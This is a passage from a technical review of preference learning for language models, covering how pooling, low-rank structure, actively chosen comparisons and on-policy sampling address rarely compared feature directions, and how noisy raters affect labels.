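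Neither experiment tests the case that matters most here. The simulated feature differences vary equally in all directions, so no dimension is systematically rare. Data can still be scarce overall. At 100 comparisons per person, a group of five has only 500, so at least 268 of the 768 directions remain unidentified even if the algorithm identifies the group's members perfectly. For the Reddit data, Liu and colleagues kept only the 42 of 76 annotators who had made more than 1,000 judgments. This excluded the people with the least data, including one who had judged only two prompts.

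They also reduced the Reddit features from 768 dimensions to as few as 100, keeping the directions in which the data varied most, and saw no clear trend in performance. They conclude that the discarded directions contribute little to predicting preferences. This may be true, but the data also contain the least evidence about those directions, so a benchmark fitted to the same data would be unlikely to show that people care about them.

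The ICML 2026 version, *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues), claims an improvement of at least 57.5% over the baselines on simulated and real data. This newer figure doesn't match the preprint's 3.39%. The preprint does report 57.5%, but as the advantage on Reddit of the group's other algorithm, which collects new comparisons, over picking pairs at random. The newer figure may come from new experiments, or it may cover only some of the comparisons with baselines. Until that is clear, it shouldn't count as evidence that pooling alone cuts suboptimality by more than half.

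### Sharing structure instead of data

A learner can also use other people's comparisons without deciding who is similar, by assuming that everyone's preferences follow a common pattern, such as a few underlying tastes that determine all of a person's weights. It can learn the pattern from other people's comparisons, and then needs much less data to estimate each person's tastes.

Suppose the learner knows from other people's comparisons that everyone values B half as much as A. The test user's weights are then $(2t, t)$, where only $t$ is unknown. The 990 comparisons of A also provide evidence about B, and the standard error of B's weight falls from 0.63 to 0.03. The learner needs no individual link, and it doesn't matter that the test user has hardly compared B.

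However, the learner's confidence now has little to do with the test user's choices about B, and the wide interval that previously warned of a possible error is gone. If this person's true weight on B is 1, the learner still estimates about 0.15 with a standard error of 0.03, answers with A, and loses 0.7 each time. The ten comparisons of B would contain about seven wins instead of the five or so that the model predicts, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

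Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply this idea to known characteristics of people, such as age and education. They write the reward as

$$r(c, a) = c^{\top}\, \Theta\, \phi(a),$$

where $c$ lists the person's characteristics and the matrix $\Theta$ determines how these affect the weight on each feature. In their example, a scientifically minded adult who asks what a star is may want to hear about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may prefer "a giant glowing ball".

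If there are $d_c$ characteristics and $d$ features, $\Theta$ has $d_c \times d$ entries, which is a lot to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that it has a low rank $k$, so only $k$ combinations of characteristics and features matter. Their algorithm fits the best matrix of that rank, uses it to project characteristics and features into a smaller space, and then chooses pessimistically in that space, with an allowance for errors in the projection. The suboptimality shrinks at the rate

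$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_c+d)\,k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{d_c\, d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a pessimistic learner that doesn't use the low rank. With ten characteristics, 768 features and a rank of 2, this replaces 7,680 parameters with about 1,556 and makes the rate roughly 2.2 times better. In this form, neither rate shows how well the data cover the best policy, so the comparison reflects the saving in parameters and not the effect of a thin dimension.

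When the matrix of preference weights has low rank, one group's comparisons can fill a gap for another group that has never compared a dimension. Suppose older readers put a weight of 0.6 on worked examples and 0.4 on jokes, while younger readers put 0.3 on worked examples and have never compared jokes. If the matrix for these two groups has rank one, the younger readers' weights must be proportional to the older readers', so their weight on jokes is 0.2. If their true weight is −0.2, the matrix has rank two and the prediction is wrong, but no comparison in the dataset would show the error.

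Lee and colleagues want their method to handle this kind of shift, for example when college students provide most of the comparisons but preschool children will use the model. This requires the effect of age to follow the same linear pattern at four as at twenty. Their method also assigns the same preferences to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so it can't adapt to a student whose tastes are unusual for a student. Off-C²PL doesn't need these characteristics because it groups people by their choices.

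Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations and on the PersonalLLM benchmark, which represents different tastes with different reward models. Its suboptimality was consistently smaller than that of a learner that trusts its estimates and that of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner. The advantage was largest when the rank was low and there were many features. The method also remained stable when they added irrelevant features, while the other two got worse. Since reward models supplied the preferences, the benchmark doesn't show whether people's preferences have a low rank.

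*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), by Park and colleagues, studies shared representations. In the simplest form of this approach, each person has their own weights on a small set of features learned from everyone's comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that the analysis assumes uniqueness, diversity and concentrability, and present their own method as an alternative that needs none of them. Roughly, these conditions mean that the data are consistent with only one representation, that people differ enough to reveal all of its features, and that the comparisons cover the relevant policies, which is again a coverage condition. If hardly anyone's comparisons vary in tone, the data provide little basis for including tone among the shared features, and every person's weights will then leave it out.

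### When nobody was asked

The pooled information matrix is the sum of the individual ones. If 40 people each compared B with O ten times, the sum contains 400 comparisons and the standard error of their average weight is about 0.1. If none of them compared B, the sum contains no information about B, however many people there are. A low-rank model can't fill this gap. In the example with older and younger readers, the prediction about jokes was possible only because the older readers had compared them.

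Whether pooling helps depends on why a dimension was rarely compared. If each person saw different pairs, other people's comparisons are likely to cover one person's gaps. But if everyone judged responses from the same models, as raters for one dataset usually do, they will tend to have the same gaps, and adding raters does little. If the pooled matrix without the penalty still has an eigenvalue of zero, evidence about the corresponding direction has to come from new comparisons.

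## How much do a few well-chosen new comparisons help?

The remedies so far work with a fixed dataset. The methods below require asking people for a few new comparisons, which relaxes the offline condition and makes the problem easier. Developers can use these methods only if they can still reach the people whose preferences they need.

In the A/B/O example, suppose the developer can pay for 100 more comparisons. If they keep the old proportions, 99 would compare A with O and one would compare B with O, and the standard error of B's weight would fall from 0.63 to 0.60. If all 100 compare B with O, it would fall to 0.19. Reaching 0.19 with the old proportions would take 10,000 new comparisons.

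The table shows how often the trusting learner and the cautious one with a 95% interval pick B, before and after the 100 aimed comparisons.

| Comparisons of B | Trusting, B worthless (weight 0) | Trusting, B valuable (weight 1) | Cautious, B worthless | Cautious, B valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 90% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 110 | 5% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 93% |

With 110 comparisons, the cautious learner does well whether B is worthless or valuable.

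### Picking the most uncertain pair

In this example, anyone can see where to aim. With hundreds of unnamed features, the learner needs a rule. A common one picks the pair of responses whose feature difference $x$ is most uncertain under the current information matrix, meaning the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{x^{\top} M^{-1} x}.$$

This is the coverage factor from the first section. It is largest for A against B, so the rule first picks that pair, which nobody has compared. After ten such comparisons, the rule starts to alternate between A against B and B against O, and 100 picks give 55 comparisons of the first pair and 45 of the second. The standard error of B's weight is again 0.19.

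The formula uses the features but not the raters' answers, so if the features stay fixed, a developer can choose all the pairs in advance and send them to raters in one batch.

Statisticians have studied such rules for decades under the name "optimal experimental design". A *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest uncertainty over all candidate pairs, and a *D-optimal* design minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects these designs with Bradley–Terry regression on embeddings and benchmarks eight selection rules on language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. If a neural network's features change during training, the information matrix is accurate only near the current parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise cautions that design methods often rely on local approximations to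 the reward model.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of rule without offline data. After $N$ labels, the learned policy's suboptimality is of order $d/\sqrt N$, where $d$ is the number of features. This guarantee covers the worst prompt, whereas most bounds in the earlier sections concern an average over prompts.

### Aiming at the thin directions

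Liu and colleagues add this kind of selection to existing data. Their algorithm ADA-Off-C²PL (A²-Off-C²PL in the preprint) starts from the comparisons that Off-C²PL has pooled for the test user. It then repeats three steps for $N$ rounds:

1. Pick the pair with the most uncertain feature difference under the pooled information matrix.
2. Ask the test user to compare the two responses.
3. Add the new feature difference to the matrix and refit the weights to all the comparisons.

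After the last round, the algorithm averages the estimates from all rounds, with extra weight on the last, and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Unlike Off-C²PL, it does not choose pessimistically. The averaging seems more useful for the proof than in practice, since the last estimate already uses every label and the earlier ones are noisier. In the A/B/O example, the last estimate would get only about two thirds of the weight.

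How much the new labels help depends on how many directions are thin. Write the eigenvalues of the information matrix in increasing order, $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \dots \le \lambda_d$. Liu and colleagues call the matrix $(d^*, N)$-*sample imbalanced* if $d^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lambda_{d^*+1} - \lambda_1 \;\ge\; \lceil N/d^* \rceil.$$

If no smaller number qualifies, $d^*$ is $d$. Roughly, $d^*$ is the number of directions whose eigenvalues are so far below the rest that $N$ labels shared among them won't make up the difference. In the A/B/O example the eigenvalues are 10 and 990, so $d^*$ is 1 for any budget of up to 980 labels.

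Their lemma then guarantees that $N$ selected labels raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least $N/d^*$, rounded down. The proof idea is simple if the learner can produce any feature difference of length up to 1. The most uncertain difference then has length 1 and points along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, so each label adds 1 to that eigenvalue until it reaches the next smallest. After that, the labels alternate between the two directions.

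Putting this into the earlier bound for pooled data gives a suboptimality of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1+\tau\sqrt{N_{\text{diff}}}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\tilde M) + N/d^*}}\right),$$

where $\tilde M$ is the pooled matrix before the new labels, $\tau$ is the linking threshold and $N_{\text{diff}}$ counts the comparisons from people with different preferences. With $d^* = 1$, 100 labels and no pooling, the quantity under the root rises from 10 to 110 in the A/B/O example. The bound shrinks by a factor of 3.3, as the standard error did.

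According to Liu and colleagues, one aimed label helps as much as $d/d^*$ labels that cover every direction equally, each of which adds at most about $1/d$ to the smallest eigenvalue. With 768 features and one thin direction, the factor would be 768. In the A/B/O example it is only 2, but one aimed label helps as much as 100 from the old mix, because only one in 100 of the old comparisons involves B.

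The numerator still contains the bias from pooling. Suppose the learner pools the test user's 110 comparisons with the 200 comparisons of B made by the person in the previous section, whose weight on B is 0.5. The estimate then centers on about 0.32, slightly above A's 0.3, and the learner wrongly picks B about 55% of the time, compared with 5% if it had used only the test user's comparisons.

The new labels could have revealed this mistake. With 110 comparisons from one person and 200 from the other, the difference between their separate estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so a test would often detect a true difference of 0.5. But the algorithm sets its links before the first new label arrives and never revises them. Testing the links again after the last round would be an easy improvement.

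### The 500-round experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same simulated people and Reddit annotators as before. The methods that use offline data started with 20% of it, or 200 comparisons per person, and all the methods then ran for 500 rounds. The table shows how much lower ADA-Off-C²PL's suboptimality was, averaged over 20 runs.

| Alternative | Reddit annotators | Simulated people |
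|---|---|---|
| Same offline start, then random pairs | 57.5% | 18.0% |
| Active selection with no offline data | 87.6% | 58.7% |

The first row tests the selection rule, because both methods start from the same data and receive the same number of labels. The second row mostly measures the value of the existing data, since the alternative lacks the test user's 200 comparisons and everything pooled from other people.

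The smaller gain on the simulated data makes sense because those data have no rare dimension to target. The Reddit features are probably less evenly distributed, which would let the rule help more. But the Reddit result again measures only agreement with a model fitted to the full dataset.

The lemma may explain little of either gain. If the algorithm doesn't link the test user to any other user, 200 comparisons leave at least 568 of the 768 directions uncovered. Then $d^*$ is at least 568, and 500 divided by 568 rounds down to zero, so the lemma guarantees no improvement. Selection can still help by covering 500 more directions, but the smallest eigenvalue doesn't measure this.

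Liu and colleagues claim a minimum of 57.5% in the ICML version. Both the 18.0% over random pairs and the preprint's 3.39% for Off-C²PL are below that.

### Pairs that nobody can produce

The lemma assumes that for every possible feature difference, some pair of responses has it, which may not be true of text responses. In the A/B/O example, which has three responses, the 100 comparisons the rule picks raise the smallest eigenvalue by 97 instead of the 100 that the lemma guarantees, because the feature difference between A and B does not point exactly along the thin direction.

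That shortfall is harmless, but others are not, because a selection rule can only choose among responses that someone has written or a model has generated. If a model produces B in 0.5% of its responses, getting 100 of them takes about 20,000 samples, which may still cost less than the human labels. If the model never produces B, more sampling won't help, and the developer has to write such responses or ask the model for them, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did when they requested responses that express diverse values.

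Correlated features can also leave a contrast unidentified. The developer can check for this before paying anyone by adding the candidate pairs to the information matrix and seeing whether any eigenvalue is still zero.

A very large pool, by contrast, is likely to waste labels on garbled or bizarre responses that no sensible policy would give. The rule favors large feature differences in directions with little data, and these responses are likely to have such differences. Restricting the pool to responses that the intended policy might plausibly give avoids some of this waste. A developer could also choose the labels that most reduce the uncertainty in the intended policy's own contrasts, which step 3 of the dataset check above already measures.

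### Sampling from the current policy

Many developers collect new labels without any rule for selecting pairs. They sample pairs from the current policy, have them labeled, update the policy and repeat. This *on-policy* training can improve coverage by itself. Kim and colleagues work out how fast coverage improves in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

Under their policies, a response $a$ has probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(a)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\theta$ is a vector of length at most $R$. The target is the best policy under a KL penalty. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under two policies. The coefficient $C$ is the worst case over all policies within distance $R$ of the target. It can be as large as $e^{2R}$ but may be much smaller.

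For a learner whose pairs all come from the starting policy, they construct problems in which an error of at most $\epsilon$ in $\theta$ requires at least about

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons. This holds for every offline method, including DPO. On-policy DPO needs, in total, about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

In offline learning, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given precision. In on-policy learning, it adds comparisons about once per round, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the required precision. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the offline expression is 100,000 and the on-policy expression is about 3,900, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

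The improvement comes from a feedback loop. The first batch has about $C$ comparisons, enough to move the policy somewhat closer to the target. The new policy covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative and moves the policy closer still. Kim and colleagues suggest using large batches early, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when precision matters.

The guarantee holds only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the target belongs to the assumed family of policies, and the fresh labels come from the people whose preferences count. If the labels come from other people, the policy converges to their preferences instead. The constants are also large, and the condition on the batch size contains an explicit factor of about 2,800 even if rewards never exceed 1 in magnitude.

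For a rare dimension, the most important condition is that the target policy's own responses vary in every direction. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the starting policy gives A, B and O as often as they appear in the dataset. If B is worthless, the target policy gives it about 0.05% of the time, so a batch of 1,000 pairs from that policy would contain about one B. The theorem still applies, but the required batch grows in inverse proportion to this variation, so it is hundreds of times larger than if the target policy gave all three responses equally often.

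On-policy sampling quickly corrects an overestimate of B. If B has won seven of its ten comparisons, the learned policy gives B 70% of the time, so about 40 of the next 100 pairs compare A with B and soon reveal the overestimate. But if people value B highly, with a weight of 1, and B has won only three of its ten comparisons by bad luck, the learned policy gives B about once in ten million responses, and the underestimate can persist indefinitely. The selection rule above would collect the same comparisons of B in both cases, because it does not depend on the answers.

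The experiments suggest that fresh data helps in general. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts, with a reward model as the labeler. Before this training, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%. Offline DPO raised it to 41.3% after three passes over its data, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. On most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods finished within about one percentage point of each other.

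The on-policy learner received new labels in every round, so its advantage might be smaller if both methods used the same number of labels. After its first round, with one batch of labels, it performed worse than offline DPO. A reward model also can't show whether the extra rounds would recover a preference that only people could report.

### Choosing the data before training

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to remove the dependence on the starting policy's coverage. In each of two rounds, half the data come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that they compute before training:

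1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that makes the largest uncertainty about any response as small as possible. This is a G-optimal design, with each response's features measured from the average.
2. Use a second G-optimal design over prompts and responses together to decide how often each prompt appears.

In the A/B/O example the first step gives each response a third of the time, so B goes from 0.5% of the responses to 33%. The designed half of the data ensures that the first round produces a policy with good coverage. The second round then samples from that policy and refines it. For small enough $\epsilon$, the total is of order

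$$\frac{d R^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, and $C$ no longer appears. The result also drops the condition that the target policy varies in every direction. Its error measure, however, gives each direction as much importance as the target policy's responses vary along it. If the target policy rarely gives B, the learner may still have a poor estimate of how people value it.

The first step requires a list of all possible responses to every prompt, which no one has for a language model. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate design problem for each prompt. Their language model experiments test on-policy training, not the two-round design, so the design's practical value is unknown.

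Earlier theoretical work had already combined old comparisons with new ones. Xiong and colleagues (2023) alternate between the best current policy and a second policy that explores where the first is uncertain. According to Kim and colleagues, this needs a batch of order $d/\epsilon^2$ and at least about $d$ rounds, with a new exploration policy each time. With $d = 768$ features, that could mean hundreds of rounds of labeling. Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, prove that combining existing comparisons with online exploration can take fewer samples than using either alone, under a weaker coverage condition than purely offline learning requires. Both methods collect new labels, unlike HyPO.

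### Uncertain pairs and close ones

An uncertain estimate doesn't always matter. If the interval for a reward difference runs from 1 to 5, the learner already knows which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore object to G- and D-optimal designs, which consider only how wide the intervals are. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

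$$\text{half-width of the interval} \;-\; |\text{estimated reward difference}|,$$

which is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero.

In the A/B/O example, suppose again that B has won seven of ten comparisons. The comparison of A with O is settled. The value is about 0.8 for A against B and 0.5 for B against O, so the rule selects A and B, the pair that determines which response is best.

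Zhao and Jun give a case in which this makes a large difference. It has $d$ unrelated pairs, one for each feature. The reward difference is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule based on uncertainty alone spreads its labels evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them to predict the preferred response in every pair. Their rule soon settles the easy pairs and uses its remaining labels on the last one, so it needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ in total. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

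Zhao and Jun set the demanding goal of predicting every pair correctly because a reward model should rank all responses, not only find the best one. But for a learner that just has to answer well, a mistake on a close pair does the least harm. In their example, the last 100 labels prevent a loss of 0.1. They also have to assume no exact ties. If B is worthless, it ties with O, and the rule would keep selecting that pair long after the choice of A was clear.

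Adaptive selection can also require extra labels, because many confidence intervals, including the one Zhao and Jun use, are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers. One of their two algorithms therefore ends by collecting fresh labels for every pair it selected in its main rounds, which roughly doubles the number of labels for those rounds. A design that chooses pairs using only their features doesn't need these extra labels.

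### Tests on language models

Active selection has a mixed record on language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. In each round, the active method first picked the prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The control picked pairs at random. Reward models and language models, including three versions of GPT-5, supplied the labels.

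Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection had higher win rates, while active selection better preserved general abilities.

The one clear benefit appeared in Gemma-2B, a model prone to collapse. With random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another, with large differences between runs. With active selection, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance in fragile models but is hard to recommend as a default. They tested only one selection method and no models above 7 billion parameters.

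This null result is weak evidence about rare dimensions. The method in the experiment selects pairs that the policy already rates very differently, which is nearly the opposite of selecting pairs it has little information about. If B had won five of its ten comparisons, its estimated weight would be 0, and the largest estimated difference would be the 0.3 between A and the other two. The method would then not favor A against B over A against O, the pair it has the most information about. A better estimate of a dimension that few prompts involve would also barely change the overall win rate.

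Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because the policy's own samples are already informative. They may be informative about general quality, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that independent samples from one model seldom differ in the values they express. If the pool contains no pairs that differ in values, neither random nor active selection can find one.

The benefit of selected data also depends on the model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that two language models trained on the same three selected subsets performed markedly differently across them. A developer who picks pairs with a small model can't assume that those pairs will suit a large one.

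### Spending labels on old recordings

New labels can sometimes be collected on existing responses. In robotics and games, for example, a developer may have many unlabeled recordings of behavior and a budget for comparing some of them. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use such a budget to separate features that usually occur together. They use the term *reward confusion* for the failure in which a learner credits the wrong feature because it accompanies the right one in most of the data.

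They built six tasks in a small grid world. In one, the agent must pick up a key, and during training most keys are yellow while most distractor objects aren't. A learner may conclude that people like yellow objects. At test time, keys and distractors come in any color. In others, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still. Because the agent usually stops at the goal, calm water looks like the purpose of the task.

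Their method, IMPEC, repeats three steps:

1. Choose the recording whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the reward model's weights.
2. Find its place by asking people to compare it with recordings already in the ranking, starting near the position the reward model predicts.
3. Derive a preference between the new recording and every other one from its position, and retrain.

Ranking gets more data from each label, since sorting 100 recordings takes fewer than 600 answers and yields up to 4,950 ordered pairs. The table compares this method's average return over five random seeds with the returns of ordinary preference learning and two other active methods.

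| Task | Ordinary | IMPEC | Information gain per pair | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC has the highest average on five of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from five seeds is weak. The other two active methods were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary learning. The averages mainly reflect how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal.

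IMPEC can work only if some recordings separate the two features. If every key had been yellow, no choice of recordings would have helped. In the three tasks whose goals change at test time, the misleading arrangement appears in about 90% of the training episodes, which leaves the other 10% to learn from.

The derived preferences also add no evidence to the original answers. Treating 4,950 derived pairs as 4,950 choices overstates the certainty, much as importance weights did. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce dozens of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation. If preferences are as weak as the 57% for A over O, a ranking based on single answers would be close to random.

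Yang and colleagues (*OPRIDE*, 2026) also choose their queries from an existing dataset and report better results with notably fewer queries on movement, manipulation and navigation tasks. They also use a discount schedule that limits overoptimization of the learned reward, so better-chosen queries may account for only part of the improvement.

### Unusual pairs may get worse labels

The calculations for the A/B/O example assume that raters judge B as carefully as they judge A. This assumption may fail for exactly the pairs that a selection rule tends to choose. Raters may have no settled opinion about an unusual response, lack the expertise to judge it, or find both options so odd that they click at random.

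If raters answer 30% of the new comparisons of B at random, the 100 labels carry only as much information as 49 careful ones when answers are split nearly 50/50. Consistent with this, *ActiveDPO* predicts that selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

Random answers also bias the estimate. Suppose people's true weight on B is 0.4, slightly above A's 0.3. Careful raters would choose B over O 60% of the time. If 30% of answers are random, this drops to 57%, and the estimated weight on B converges to 0.28. If raters labelled A carefully, the learner will eventually choose A, however many more comparisons of B with O it collects. Comparing A with B directly is safer, because random answers move the result towards 50% without changing which response wins more often.

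A more general fix is to model each rater's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common version in which each rater has a parameter that multiplies the reward difference. Near a tie, a rater whose parameter is half the usual value provides a quarter of the information, so the learner can choose raters as well as pairs. One parameter per rater isn't enough, though, if the same person is reliable on everyday questions but guesses on legal ones.

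Developers can measure how often raters answer at random by including unusual pairs in which one response is clearly better. If the true reward difference is 3, careful raters pick the better response 95% of the time, and raters who answer 30% at random pick it 82% of the time. About 100 such checks would usually be enough to tell the two kinds of raters apart.
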